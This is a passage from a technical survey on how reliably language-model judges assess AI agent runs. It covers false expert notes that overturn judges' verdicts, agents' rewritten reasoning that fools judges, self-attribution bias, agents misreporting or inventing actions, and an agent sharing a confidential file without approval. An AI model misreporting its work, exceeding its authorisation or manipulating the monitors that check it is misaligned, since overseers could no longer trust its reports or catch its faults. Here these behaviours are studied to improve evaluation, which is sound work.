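| GPT-OSS-120B | 691 of 980 | 196 (28%) | 120 of 289 (42%) | 6–48% |
| Qwen3-235B | 707 of 980 | 169 (24%) | 126 of 273 (46%) | 12–77% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 731 of 978 | 78 (11%) | 81 of 247 (33%) | 3–27% |

Brown and colleagues' headline figure, a harmful flip rate of up to 40%, matches Opus's average when each dataset counts equally. The 77% is Qwen's rate on database tasks, where it flipped 36 of 47 correct verdicts. Opus was the most accurate judge without the note, at 76.3%. If the note appeared only on runs that a judge had assessed correctly, Opus would be the least accurate, at 47.0%.

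Tool access gave some protection. All four judges changed wrong verdicts more often than correct ones, and Sonnet changed its wrong verdicts three times as often as its correct ones. If the note alone had determined their verdicts, the two rates would have been about the same.

Some of the flips may be ordinary variation, since the study doesn't report a second round without the note that would show how often verdicts change on their own. Suppose a judge reaches the right verdict on a borderline run 70% of the time. The majority of three attempts is then right 78% of the time, so 22% of the correct majorities on such runs would flip in a second round even without the note. To rule out noise, Brown and colleagues always used a note that went against the judge's first verdict, but any random change from that verdict would go in the same direction.

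A weaker note helps separate the effect of the expert's note from noise. Its imaginary writer admits to having "only skimmed" the run and thinks the agent may not have finished. Averaged across judges and datasets, this note flipped 11% of correct verdicts, compared with 31% for the expert's note. Much of the 11% could be noise, but the 20-point gap is harder to dismiss because both figures include the same kind of noise.

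### Which notes have the most effect

To compare different notes, Brown and colleagues gave Sonnet failed runs and asked which of seven or nine listed kinds of error each run contained. The note named every kind on the list. If Sonnet marked two of seven kinds without the note and five with it, the note had led it to mark three of the remaining five, or 60%.

| Feature of the note | Share of remaining errors that Sonnet marked |
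|---|---|
| Framing | States that the errors are present: 65%; asks the judge to check for them: 22% |
| Source | Domain expert: 80%; reviewer: 69%; no source: 62%; automated checker: 54%; earlier language-model judge: 38% |
| Confidence | "Definitely": 62%; "likely": 41%; "appearing": 35%; "possibly": 22% |
| Position | System prompt: 77%; user message after the trajectory: 66%; one added agent turn: 43% |

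The note was most effective when it stated a fact confidently and was attributed to a human expert. Attributing it to a machine made it less effective than giving no source. A note that named a source but made no claim had about the same effect as filler text of the same length.

There is no independent record of which errors each run contained, so some of the new marks may be right. This matters most for the notes that contained only a request to check, because a judge given a list of specific errors to look for may find some it had missed.

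In the pass-or-fail test, notes claiming failure usually overturned a larger share of correct verdicts than notes claiming success. The gap ranged from 23 percentage points on command-line tasks (28% against 5%) to 39 on web research (53% against 14%). One likely reason is that a single unmet requirement fails a run, and a judge can nearly always find a minor fault. In one web-research run, the agent named a Wikipedia page in a footnote but did not give its address. Sonnet accepted this when there was no note, but counted the missing address as an unmet requirement when a note claimed failure.

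Bug fixes showed the opposite pattern. Notes claiming success overturned 36% of correct verdicts, while notes claiming failure overturned 21%. Brown and colleagues suspect that the agent's own passing tests made success easier to believe. Quinn and colleagues consider approving a broken agent the worse mistake, and by that standard this result makes software the most worrying of the five settings.

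### How the judges go wrong

In one run, an agent had to copy 200 customer records into a database. With or without the note, the judge counted 200 new rows and confirmed that the required fields were correct. Without the note, it passed the run with 99% confidence. With the note, it acknowledged that the evidence pointed to success, wrote "I defer to the expert's judgment with moderate confidence", and failed the run.

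Brown and colleagues had three language models compare each harmful flip with the same judge's assessment without the note, and sort the flips into three types:

- Over-trust, as in the database example, where the judge reaches the right conclusion and then abandons it.
- Hallucination, where the judge invents evidence or a requirement. One agent had sorted nine files correctly by size, but the judge failed it on the theory that the official check would look in a different folder.
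- Under-investigation, where the judge stops too soon. One agent should have analysed a database of 300,024 employees but made its own tables with 12 rows. Without a note, the judge found the real tables and scored the work 25 out of 100 for completeness. With a note claiming success, it made 11 tool calls instead of 30 and gave a score of 95.

Over-trust made up 67% to 75% of harmful flips for the two Claude judges. The other two judges had a more even mix. These shares also cover ratings of qualities such as completeness, which had no programmatic check. When three people labelled 97 flips in pass-or-fail verdicts, the majority label was over-trust for 73% of them. The language models' labels matched the people's on 74% of the flips, but the models labelled 26 flips as hallucinations, compared with nine for the people.

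Deferring to an expert can be reasonable. Suppose a judge that is right 76% of the time disagrees with an expert who is right 90% of the time. If their errors are independent, the judge is right in only 26% of these disagreements. But if the judge has counted the rows and is justifiably 99% sure, it is still 92% likely to be right after hearing the expert. In the database run, the judge was wrong to defer because it had already made a decisive check.

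This may also be why longer investigations did not make the Claude judges' verdicts more stable. Their flip rate rose slightly with the number of turns they took (correlations of 0.21 and 0.23), while it fell for the other two judges. However, the judges chose how long to investigate, so they may have taken more turns on harder runs. *AJ-Bench* also found that more reasoning effort does not reliably make tool-using judges more accurate.

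A judge's explanation does not reliably reveal the problem, even though the judge in the database run openly cited the expert. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) labeled the same answers as coming from an expert, another person, a language model or an unknown source. The judges favored the sources in that order, but their explanations almost never mentioned the labels.

### Warnings and other fixes

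Brown and colleagues tried four fixes on Sonnet. Before any fix, the note overturned 18% of correct verdicts in this comparison, compared with 11% in the pooled counts. The last column gives the estimated net effect on 100 runs, assuming that Sonnet gets 75 right without a note and that the note always contradicts it.

| Fix | Correct verdicts overturned | Wrong verdicts corrected | Net change in correct verdicts |
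|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 30% | −6 |
| One-line warning that earlier reviews may be unreliable | 5% | 12% | −1 |
| Guidance based on the judge's past mistakes | 8% | 13% | −3 |
| Second pass that overturns poorly supported fails | 16% | 29% | −5 |
| Requirement to cite evidence for each criterion | 16% | 19% | −7 |

The researchers stress that the two most effective fixes also removed more than half of the useful corrections. That loss matters because about a third of the corrections across the four judges came from better investigation. In one case, a judge with the note found an archived copy of a blocked web page, while the same judge without the note assumed the agent's claim about the page was true. Still, correct verdicts outnumber wrong ones by three to one, so on these figures the warning is worth having.

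The warning may not work as well elsewhere. Brown and colleagues knew exactly what kind of note the judge would see when they wrote it. When Kapetanovic and colleagues told a judge to disregard the prior score, the overall effect on its scores did not shrink.

What an agent says can also mislead a judge. AgentRewardBench includes cases where judges trusted an agent's mistaken account. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) found that rewriting only an agent's stated reasoning makes judges mark more failed runs as successful.

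### Taking evidence away

A false note gives the judge no good reason to change its verdict, but missing evidence might, because the judge may no longer be able to tell whether the run succeeded, even though the outcome hasn't changed.

Gao (2026), in *AgentEval*, tested this with 192 runs in which agents handled product returns for a simulated shop. The complete records show that the agents carried out the return correctly in 187 runs and incorrectly in five. Gao made a copy of each record, deleted the fields needed to check the return, and gave the copy to two versions of a checking program. The basic version marked all 192 runs as failed, while the version that allows for missing evidence marked them all as unresolved.

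The basic version was wrong about 187 runs and right about the other five only by luck. It did not distinguish between a failed task, where the evidence shows that the agent missed a requirement, and an unavailable measurement, where the evidence needed to decide is missing. The test supports having a separate "unresolved" verdict. But both versions follow fixed rules, and the second received a list of the fields that Gao had withheld, so the test does not show whether a language-model judge would notice missing evidence without being told.

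Unresolved cases can also be carried into an overall success rate. In another test, Gao hid one field in 96 of the 192 runs, chosen at random. The remaining evidence established 92 successes and four failures, so the success rate had to lie between

92/192 = 47.9% and (92 + 96)/192 = 97.9%

The true rate was 97.4%. Counting the missing cases as failures would have given 47.9%.

In *Endpoint-Conditioned Process Value*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026) varied the evidence available to a language-model judge, Qwen3-32B. They used 1,255 runs in which agents tried to write a test that would detect a known software bug. A good test had to fail on the faulty code, pass once the bug was fixed, and still fail after an unrelated change. The judge rated the agent's work, and the researchers measured how well its ratings separated good tests from bad ones.

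Replacing every tool output with a placeholder lowered the judge's AUROC from 0.728 with the full trajectory to 0.718, a difference well within the margin of error. The judge apparently did about as well when it had only the agent's own account, which is a concern if agents can misreport their work. A smaller judge, Qwen3-14B, did worse without the tool outputs. But AUROC measures only how well a judge ranks the runs, so individual ratings may have changed more than these figures suggest.

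Telling Qwen3-32B how the agent's test had behaved on the faulty code raised its AUROC to 0.831. That information is relevant evidence, not a source of bias, because a test that passes on the faulty code or doesn't run can't be a good one. But scores from judges given different evidence aren't comparable. Planted faults raise the same issue, and *trajectory-judge* (2026) labels each one by whether it reaches the judge's input.

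### Finished runs and unfinished ones

When a tester changes only the note, any change in the verdict must come from the note or from chance, and the tester can separate the two by repeating the assessment. This gives cleaner causal evidence than agreement with human labels. But it applies to runs that have already ended, where the judge has to establish what happened. A judge that scores the twelfth of forty tool calls has to predict how well the continuation policy will do from there, which no one can check by querying a database.

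Testing a judge on a fixed collection of runs can also miss a bias that appears in use. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) found that models rate an action as safer or more correct when it appears as their own earlier turn than when a user presents the same action. The effect was much weaker if another model had produced the action. In one comparison on code, the AUROC was 0.92 for patches the judging model had just written and 0.99 for another model's patches in the same position, so a tester who used only the other model's patches would have missed the problem.

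A tester could extend the design to predictions by pausing a run halfway and adding a note to the judge's copy of the run but not to the agent's. This would measure the judge's bias on unfinished work, but not its sensitivity to value.

Yan and colleagues tested prediction on a small scale by giving the judge only the first four actions of runs that could last up to 14. Its ratings raised the AUROC for predicting a good test by 0.061 over a baseline built from the same early part of the run. But the prediction was about the whole run, and a promising start may reflect an easy task more than the agent's choice of action.

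## What do faults planted in tool calls reveal about judges?

Unlike a false note, a planted fault makes the agent's work worse, so a judge's verdict should change. The tester adds one known fault, such as a refund of the wrong amount, to a clean run and has the judge assess the faulty and original runs separately. Software engineers have done the same for half a century in mutation testing, where they put small bugs into a program and count how many its tests catch.

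### Counting only the flags that the fault caused

A judge's recall, the share of faulty runs it flags, can be high for reasons that have nothing to do with the faults. Paired discrimination corrects for this by subtracting the judge's flags on the clean twins:

Δ = share of faulty runs flagged − share of their clean twins flagged

Suppose a judge flags 50 of 100 faulty runs and 50 of their 100 clean twins. Its recall is 50%, but Δ = 0.50 − 0.50 = 0. A judge that flags 50 faulty runs and no clean twins has the same recall and a Δ of 0.50.

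Very different judges can have a Δ of zero. One might flag both versions of the same 50 tasks because of something about those tasks. Another might flag each run at random with probability one half, so that it flags only the faulty version in about 25 of the 100 pairs and only the clean version in about 25 others. The random judge's Δ has a standard error of √50/100, or about 0.07, so a measured Δ of 0.1 on 100 pairs could easily be due to chance.

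### Six faults at a support desk

Mohammadi built *trajectory-judge* around a simulated support desk that handles refund requests. The agent is a script that always follows the desk's written procedure. It verifies the customer, looks up the order, reads the refund policy and checks eligibility. Then it either refunds the authorised amount or escalates the case, and replies to the customer. To plant a fault, a program changes the script's list of calls at one step and runs the new list in a fresh copy of the environment, so every tool output is genuine. The refund tool does not require an eligibility check, so an agent can skip the check and still pay the right amount.

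The test set has 100 clean runs and 50 runs with each of six faults. Mohammadi labelled every faulty run by whether the reply to the customer had changed and whether the case still ended with the right refund or escalation.

Two of the judges use the same model, Qwen2.5 14B. The reply-only judge is given the request and the final reply. The step-checking judge is given the whole run and instructions to check each step against the procedure. The table gives each judge's recall, followed by its Δ on the 251 faulty runs whose clean twins it also assessed.

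| Planted fault | Reply | Outcome | Reply-only judge | Step-checking judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looks up the order again instead of reading the policy | Same | Right | 34%; 0 | 100%; +1.00 |
| Asks for the policy on an invented product code | Same | Right | 34%; 0 | 100%; +1.00 |
| Refunds the full price without checking eligibility | Same | Right unless a restocking fee applies | 74%; 0 | 100%; +1.00 |
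| Refunds the full price despite a restocking fee | Same | Wrong | 76%; 0 | 100%; +1.00 |
| Stops early and sends a holding message | Changed | Wrong | 100%; +0.66 | 96%; +0.96 |
| Adds an invented promise to the reply | Changed | Right | 50%; +0.16 | 18%; +0.18 |

The zeros had to be there, because when a fault leaves the reply unchanged, the reply-only judge receives the same text for the faulty run and its clean twin. Its recall on those faults therefore reflects only how often it flags such replies. It flagged 33 of the 50 clean runs in which a refund was due or already paid, and none of the other 50. The two refund faults can occur only where a refund is due, and the judge often flagged clean runs of such cases, which is why recall on these faults is above 70%. The two faults in fetching the policy occur in every kind of case, and recall on them is 34%, almost the same as the judge's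 33% flag rate on clean runs.

Recall of this sort is also unstable. When Mohammadi reran the reply-only prompt on a newer version of the software that serves the model, recall on the same four faults fell to between 20% and 26%, and Δ was still zero.

A tester needs both labels, because sorting the faults by outcome doesn't solve the problem. The reply-only judge's paired figures are +0.39 for faults that spoiled the outcome and +0.05 for the rest, and the +0.39 comes entirely from runs that stopped early, where the reply had changed. The shares of faults it flagged, 84% and 45%, would on their own make the judge look good at noticing serious faults.

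Llama 3.1 8B was a more extreme case. With the step-checking prompt, it flagged 397 of the 400 runs, which gave it the highest recall of the five judges, at 99%, but a Δ of about zero. Yet it named the planted step in 222 of the 297 faulty runs it flagged, so it may have detected something about the faults that its yes-or-no verdicts did not reflect.

The step-checking judge was weakest on the agent's reply. It caught one invented promise, an apologetic voucher offer, in all 8 runs, but caught the other three invented promises only once in 42 runs. In one run, the agent claimed to have cancelled a subscription that appears nowhere in the record. The judge approved each step and passed the run with a confidence of 0.92. A majority vote over three samples from the same model tripled the cost and didn't help, because all three samples shared most of the misses.

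### What the judge sees and what it has to do

The two Qwen judges differ in their instructions as well as their evidence, so Mohammadi also tested the other two combinations. Telling the reply-only judge to check each step left Δ at about zero on the faults that don't change the reply. Showing the judge every step but asking only about the reply gave a Δ of +0.69 on those faults. That version still caught all 100 refund faults, but only 32 of 50 invented product codes and 6 of 50 repeated lookups. The judge needed to see the steps to catch these faults, and its instructions determined which ones it flagged.

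*Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (Ghafouri, 2026) used paired discrimination on agents that read patient records and order tests and drugs. The study planted 416 faults of eight kinds, such as using another patient's number, multiplying a dose by ten or skipping a required laboratory check. Six open-weight models judged the runs with increasing amounts of evidence. These averages are for judges prompted to examine each step.

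| Evidence shown | Δ, final answer unchanged | Δ, final answer changed | Clean runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task and final answer | −0.01 | 0.00 | 54% |
| Plus tool calls | 0.46 | 0.16 | 39% |
| Plus the record system's responses | 0.81 | 0.68 | 7% |
| Plus the agent's reasoning | 0.81 | 0.59 | 6% |

With a more general prompt, the judges that saw only the answer flagged 56% of clean runs. Showing judges the tool outputs reduced false alarms the most, because without them a judge can't tell whether an order was justified. Showing them the agent's reasoning didn't help overall, and it lowered Δ by 0.18 on runs where the agent misreported a clinical value, the hardest type of fault to detect. Ghafouri reviewed 40 verdicts that had passed faulty runs. In nine of them, the judge acknowledged that the reported value contradicted the record but still called the run safe.

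In 60 control runs, Ghafouri also made edits that preserved values, either reordering the fields of a request or adding a trailing zero to a reported number. The verdicts changed little, whereas a judge that flagged any alteration would have changed its verdicts.

Rules and judges caught different faults. The benchmark's original grader accepted all 38 runs with a skipped laboratory check, because the order itself was correct. A stricter rule-based checker caught all 38, and together with a majority of the judges it caught 97% of all the faults. These results are a poor measure of the checker's false alarms, because Ghafouri chose only clean runs that the checker accepted.

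False alarms matter a lot in practice because real faults are much rarer than planted ones. If 1% of runs were faulty, only a quarter of the strongest judge's warnings would be correct. Mohammadi's step-checking judge flagged none of 100 clean runs, but its actual false-alarm rate could still be as high as 3.6%. At that rate, if 5% of runs were faulty, only 55% of its warnings would be correct.

Planted faults may also be easier to catch than natural ones. When Qwen2.5 14B ran the support desk itself for 60 episodes, the rule checker flagged 13, all for stopping early. The step-checking judge caught 6 of those 13, compared with 44 of 50 planted early stops in the same session. The seven it missed ended with a message that read like a resolution, while the planted ones all ended with the same holding message.

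### Faults in research agents

*Time to REFLECT* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on agents that search for sources and write long reports. A language model planted one of 17 kinds of fault at a chosen place in a run or report. Two annotators then checked each pair of original and edited versions to confirm that the fault was at that place only in the edited version, and that the edit had introduced no other major problem. They agreed closely (a kappa of 0.86, where 1 is perfect). The final set has 140 pairs with faults in reasoning, 132 in tool use and 200 in the report.

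Fourteen models scored each version separately, and a model judged a pair correctly if it gave the clean version a strictly higher score. GPT-OSS-120B had the highest accuracy on reasoning (45.7%), and GPT-5.3-Codex had the highest on tool use (54.5%) and reports (47.5%).

These figures are below the 50% expected from tossing a coin, but ties count as failures. Qwen3-32B got none of the 140 reasoning pairs right, almost certainly because it gave most of them equal scores. Accuracy doesn't distinguish ties from preferences for the faulty version. A judge that prefers the clean version in 45 of 100 pairs, ties in 50 and prefers the faulty one in 5 is 45% accurate and has a net preference of +0.40. A judge that prefers the clean version in 45 and the faulty one in 55 is also 45% accurate, but its net preference is −0.10.

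A tie can even be the right answer when the planted fault is small. One fault changes "admits" to "admit" in a technical report, and others replace one search query in a long investigation. The judges rated whole runs from 1 to 5 on qualities such as coherence and density of information, and one weaker query hardly seems to justify lowering a rating by a full point. Accuracy rose when the judges saw only the run so far and the next step. On the reasoning faults, GPT-5.4 rose from 37.1% to 55.7% and Gemini 3.1 Pro from 24.1% to 55.4%.

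GPT-5.4 detected the wrong choice of tool in 10 of 11 pairs, but it correctly judged only 37% of pairs in which the agent made claims that its sources did not support. The invented promises at the support desk and the misreported clinical values are failures of the same kind. In all three studies, judges had trouble comparing what an agent said with what its tools had returned.

### When the faulty version is no worse

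The *REFLECT* study used annotators to confirm that each planted fault was real. *BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) proposes doing without them by starting with a good run and damaging it. The original must then be better, so the label is correct by construction. KC describes nine ways to damage an agent's trajectory but reports results only for written answers, and says that real tool-calling tasks would need more careful validation.

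The argument holds only if every edit lowers the quality, as KC acknowledges. For at least five of the nine edits, whether it does depends on the tool and the task.

| Edit | Why the run may be no worse |
|---|---|
| Add a nonsense argument to a call | The tool may ignore arguments it doesn't recognise |
| Repeat some steps | Repeated reads may be harmless if the agent has steps to spare |
| Remove an intermediate step | The step may have been unnecessary |
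| Insert a call to a tool that doesn't exist | The call would return an error, and the agent could carry on |
| Alter the result a tool returned | The tool is at fault, and the agent's choice of call was as good as before |

Even corrupting an argument can be harmless, for instance if it raises the maximum number of search results from 10 to 12. The benchmark would then penalize a judge for correctly scoring both versions equally.

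Software testers call a changed program that behaves exactly like the original an equivalent mutant. *Boosting LLMs for Mutation Generation* (2026) notes that no general procedure can decide whether a mutant is equivalent, but that equivalents are usually rare enough to ignore. There is less reason to expect them to be rare among altered tool calls, since many tools tolerate sloppy input and many agents recover from errors. *Mutation Testing for Multi-Agent Workflows* (2026) runs each altered workflow and counts it as detected only if the alteration changes how the agents coordinate, what they achieve or whether they call a forbidden tool. The evaluation took 29,601 agent runs for 1,084 altered workflows.

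Even after running both versions, a tester must decide what counts as success. In 175 of the 300 faulty runs at the support desk, the customer's case still ended correctly, so those edits lowered the value only if success also requires following the procedure. Mohammadi prompted the step-checking judge to fail runs that reached the right answer in the wrong way, so its verdicts fit this stricter standard. To check a judge of outcomes with the same runs, the tester would have to reverse the expected answer for the 175 that ended correctly.

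### An edited call with the old output

An edit to a recorded tool call can also produce a run that never happened. In KC's example, an agent asks a weather tool about Paris and learns that it is 15 degrees and partly cloudy. One of KC's edits reverses a text argument, which would change "Paris" to "siraP". Unless the tester reruns the call, the record would show the tool receiving a meaningless city name and returning the weather in Paris.

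If a test changes a tool call but keeps the old output, a judge can notice the mismatch without knowing whether the call was good, which makes the judge look more skilled than it is. The old output can also hide the fault. If a badly worded search still appears to return the right articles, the judge has good reason to think the wording did no harm.

The edits in the *REFLECT* study can make a run inconsistent, because Wang, He and colleagues leave the surrounding steps and their outputs unchanged. In one pair, the original agent searches for results from a dark-matter experiment called PandaX-4T, while the edited agent searches again for XENONnT, which it has already covered. Any later step that draws on the PandaX-4T results would now refer to something the agent never looked for. The annotators confirmed that the fault was present, but this doesn't show that the rest of the run could have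 followed from it.

In one group of its edited trajectories, *Aligning Agents via Planning* avoids a mismatch between calls and outputs by changing only what the assistant writes. The recorded calls and outputs still match, but these edits test the judge on the agent's words, not its actions. Ghafouri reran edited requests for data on a fresh server. Edited orders needed no rerun because that server acknowledges orders without saving them. ToolPRMBench's unexecuted alternatives have no output, so the judge has to decide from the call alone.

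Mohammadi replays the edited list of calls, which produces real tool outputs but not the agent's real reaction to them. For example, if the scripted agent requests the policy for an invented product code, it gets an error and continues as if nothing had happened. A live agent might well correct the code and try again, and the step's value depends on how likely the agent is to do so.

*SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) plants faults during live agent runs, so the agent can react to them. The faults are in the tools' outputs, so they test agents more than judges. In one, an airline's booking tool reports a successful change without making it. *SSCBench* plants faults only in tasks that the agent has already solved without them.

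In 101 of 141 runs, the agent relied on the false report. In 57 of those 101, the agent never looked at the booking again, so nothing in the trajectory contradicted the report. Even a judge that reads every step can't see the fault in these runs. In another 27, contradicting evidence appeared only after the agent had relied on the report.

Faults planted in live runs are realistic, but the runs can't be compared in exactly matched pairs. In 11 of 89 groups of repeated runs, the order of events differed even though the fault, task and agent were the same. For example, the contradicting evidence could arrive before the agent's mistake in one run and after it in another. A tester would therefore have to compare averages over many runs rather than single pairs.

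### Which step, and how much worse?

A judge can detect that a run is faulty without being able to identify the faulty step. *TelemetrySuffBench* (Zhu and Pu, 2026) contains 96 clean runs and 108 pairs of faulty runs in which an agent updates the wrong record. Both runs in a pair fail in the same way, but the wrong reference enters at a different step. When five models saw only an outline of each run, with details such as the types of event and whether each one succeeded, they detected faults almost perfectly (an F1 score of at least 99.5%) but identified the step where the fault began in at most 0.5% of cases. With the full record, they identified it in 34% to 97% of cases, depending on the model.

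A high Δ for whole runs is weak evidence that a judge can score single steps, because the judge may achieve it just by reacting to an error message at the end. Zhu and Pu's design is a better control, since a judge that reacts only to the final failure will treat both faulty runs alike.

Like accuracy on ToolPRMBench, paired discrimination gives every fault the same weight. MedGemma, a medical version of Google's Gemma 3 model, had a Δ of 0.73 on Ghafouri's full records, close to the general version's 0.81. But it failed to flag four of the nine runs in which the agent ordered ten times the right dose, and no other judge missed any. Ghafouri assigned each fault a level of potential harm by rule, without clinician review.

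Kanda, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *WORKFLOWPERTURB*, removed 10%, 30% or 50% of the steps from 4,973 written workflows. GPT-4o compared each version with the original, and its scores fell as more steps were removed but hardly changed when steps were only reworded. The researchers give a workflow that has lost 30% of its steps a reference score of 0.7. They say explicitly that this measures the size of the edit, not the risk of running the edited workflow. A booking workflow may still work well without three optional checks, but it is useless without its payment step.

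For the same reason, we usually can't estimate k, the judge's sensitivity to value, from a planted fault. A 0.2 drop in a judge's score is far too small if the fault ruins the task, but far too large if the agent would have fixed it on its next call.

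## How are pairs of alternative actions built in sandboxes?

A tester can measure how much worse one action is than another by running both from the same state and comparing how the task ends. This requires an environment that a program can save and copy, usually a sandbox. A sandbox is an isolated computer or a simulated service, where a wrong refund moves no real money. The result is a counterfactual action pair, two alternative actions from the same state, each with its own value.

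### Save, fork, act, continue, grade

The tester stops the agent just before a decision and saves the state of the environment together with the history. A program then forks the saved state, making one copy for each action. Each copy runs a different action, after which the same continuation policy takes over and finishes the task. Finally, the same success check grades every copy. The difference in value is

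ΔQ = Q(s, h, a) − Q(s, h, a′)

with the same s and h in both terms, so the difficulty of the task can't explain the difference. In the refund example, the tester would save the state just after the timeout. One copy retries without the key, and the other looks up the refunds first. If the original refund went through, only the first copy ends with a duplicate.

The last two steps are easy to get wrong. In *Agents' Last Doubt*, Liu, Jiao and colleagues (2026) describe a shortcut that ruined one of their datasets. They forked simulated customer-service tasks from τ²-bench and, to save compute, stopped each branch after a fixed number of turns. The benchmark's grader gives zero to any run that does not end on its own. Handing the case over was the only action that ended a run at once, so every other action got a zero. A controller trained on these values chose the handover in all 6,771 test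 decisions.

### Forcing a category of action

The main dataset in *Agents' Last Doubt* comes from ToolSandbox, a benchmark where an agent talks to a simulated user and the agent's tool calls change a state that later calls depend on. The dataset covers 1,036 decision points from 82 families of related tasks. At each point, the researchers ran every category of action the situation allowed, which gave 3,115 outcomes, or about three per point.

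| Category | What the agent does | Outcomes | Critical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask | Asks the user for missing information | 1,028 | 4.3% |
| Search | Looks something up without changing the state | 1,008 | 4.8% |
| Act reversibly | Makes a change that it can undo | 861 | 3.4% |
| Commit irreversibly | Makes a change that nobody can undo | 218 | 3.7% |

A critical error is an irreversible action that the environment accepts without the required authorization. Asking a question is not a critical error, so the errors in branches that began with a question must have come from other steps.

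The grade for each branch is its utility:

utility = success − λ × cost − η × critical error

Each type of interaction has a fixed cost, and the researchers set both weights, λ and η, to 1. A branch that succeeds at a cost of 0.3 scores 0.7, while one that succeeds at a cost of 0.1 but contains a critical error scores −0.1.

Each action got a single rollout at temperature zero, where the model always picks its most probable next token. The recorded utility is therefore one result rather than an average. When Liu and colleagues repeated the labelling, the best action changed at nearly half of the decision points.

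For testing a judge, the bigger limitation is how they forced each action. They offered the agent only the tools in one category, required a tool call, and let the agent write it. One branch might begin with a question from the Ask category, "Which Sarah do you mean?", and the other with a search of the contacts list. These actions differ in tool, arguments, length and whether the user has to do anything, so a correct preference doesn't show which of these differences the judge responded to, as with ToolPRMBench.

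The values also describe categories of action more than particular calls. The researchers trained a small controller, SURE-Act, to choose a category. Its input contains the recent history and a marker naming the candidate category. At all 605 decision points where they compared the inputs for two alternatives, the texts differed by only one token. So the controller predicts, for example, what happens if the agent searches in its usual way, while a judge of tool calls has to assess the exact search.

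### What the controller gained from the pairs

On held-out task families from the same pool, SURE-Act's choices beat the best single category by 0.009 in utility, while a perfect chooser would have gained 0.111. On 89 new families, SURE-Act's advantage was zero.

Liu and colleagues then let the controller steer a live agent, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model. The controller overrode the agent at 93% of decision points, and the benchmark score, which runs from 0 to 1, fell by 0.071. They added a rule that permanently returns control to the agent once the controller has proposed the same category three times in a row. With this rule, overrides fell to 23% of decision points, and the score was 0.034 higher than the unaided agent's.

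The continuation policy probably explains much of the drop without the rule. Each recorded utility measures the outcome of one forced turn followed by the agent's own choices. If the controller overrides nearly every turn, the agent no longer makes those choices, so the utilities don't apply to what actually happens. The same would be true for a judge tested on these pairs and then used to steer every step.

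It is unclear how much the pairs themselves helped. A schedule that intervened about as often as the controller, but always with the same category, did slightly worse, though the difference was within the margin of error. The full system also raised the average score on the new task families by 0.022 to 0.058 for three sizes of agent. For the two smaller agents, these gains could be due to the particular choice of task families. Critical errors became more common in every case where the researchers reported them.

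They also ran what was in effect a controlled perturbation test. In each of 24 pairs of scenarios, one version put a missing fact in the environment, where the controller could find it by searching, and the other put it in the simulated user's private knowledge, where the controller could get it only by asking. The better action should therefore differ between the two versions. The controller ranked searching above asking in both versions of all 24 pairs, so it was not using the fact's location. Its overall utility scores could not have shown this, because searching is often the right choice.

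### Letting the agent write its own alternatives

Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Davinci-Tool*, fork on complete turns instead of categories. They had already trained a 30-billion-parameter agent on successful runs in synthetic environments. Each environment has a state that a program can restore and executable checks on the outcome. To improve the agent further, they needed pairs of better and worse decisions.

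The agent first completes a task at temperature 0, and the researchers call this run the trunk. They save the state at up to ten decisions along it. At each saved point, they keep the trunk's decision and sample two alternatives from the same agent at temperature 1. For each alternative, they restore the state, run it, and let the agent finish at temperature 0. A branch succeeds only if it passes every check. The trunk's ending serves as the result for its decision at every saved point, so a task needs at most 1 + 10 × 2 = 21 complete runs.

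With this reuse, every decision on a trunk would have the same value if the agent and environment were perfectly repeatable, because each leads to the same ending. Suppose the agent makes seven sensible decisions and ruins the task with the eighth. The first seven all get a value of 0. A sampled alternative to the second decision may be no more sensible, but if it happens to lead the agent to avoid the later mistake, it gets a 1 and becomes the preferred action. These values are correct for an agent that always continues at temperature zero, but for one that samples its actions, both decisions might be worth 0.6.

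The researchers kept at most one pair per fork, always one success and one failure, and ended up with 1,150 pairs. They used these for Direct Preference Optimization, which trains a model to make the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one. The agent's scores on three benchmarks rose by 2.2 to 3.4 percentage points. The preferred turns average 68 tokens and the rejected ones 70, so a judge's general preference for short or long turns probably wouldn't help it much on these pairs. But the researchers didn't match the turns within each pair, so the two may differ in tool, arguments and explanation at once.

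### Branches at a safety decision

Some branches are more like edits. *BLINDSPOT* (Asif, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) starts from a recorded run and a snapshot taken just before a safety-critical action. In its example, a user asks the agent to send a confidential report to an outside consultant and says that management has approved it. No approval is on record, but the agent tries to share the file. In the alternative branch, the messages, tool outputs and environment state are the same, but the agent requests approval instead.

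Possible interventions also include narrowing the request, checking the policy, asking for clarification and blocking the action. Comparing several of them at the same point can identify the least restrictive one that prevents the harm. Blocking the action would be safe, but asking for approval may be just as safe and still let the user finish the job.

Asif and colleagues mark a branch as "executed" if they reran it from the snapshot, "validated" if fixed checks of the policy or state were enough to establish its effect, and "estimated" if they inferred the outcome. They report the three kinds separately. A policy check can prove that blocking the request prevents the leak, but it can't show whether the agent would still complete the rest of the task, so only executed branches can supply a step value.

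The benchmark also has "safe twins", which change the circumstances of an action. In the twin of the consultant scenario, the user wants the same report sent to an authorized colleague in the finance department, so the agent should share it. A judge that marks down any sharing of a confidential document would assess the original scenario correctly but not the twin.

### Pairs from a simulator that runs no tools

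Running every branch takes a lot of resources, and Li and colleagues mostly avoid it in *Choosing Before Acting*. They train a model to compare possible next tool calls, using pairs from three sources that each rely on an assumption instead of forking the run.

The first source is logs of past runs. The researchers group runs of the same task that had reached the same point, judging by the tools used so far, a compressed record of the arguments, and recent outputs. If some runs in a group then used tool A and others used tool B, each tool's value is the share of its runs that succeeded. These are real outcomes, but the comparison assumes the runs were otherwise alike. Two runs with identical visible histories can have different hidden states. The runs may also come from different agents, and if stronger agents prefer tool A, their skill will make A look better than it is.

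The second source is what they call a sandbox, although it executes no tools. It is a graph in which each tool is a node and each arrow records that one tool followed another in the logs. For each simulated world, the program draws a success probability p for every tool and a reliability r for every arrow. It then picks two tools that could come next, extends each into a short path, and multiplies the numbers along the path:

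value of a path = (product of all p) × (product of all r)

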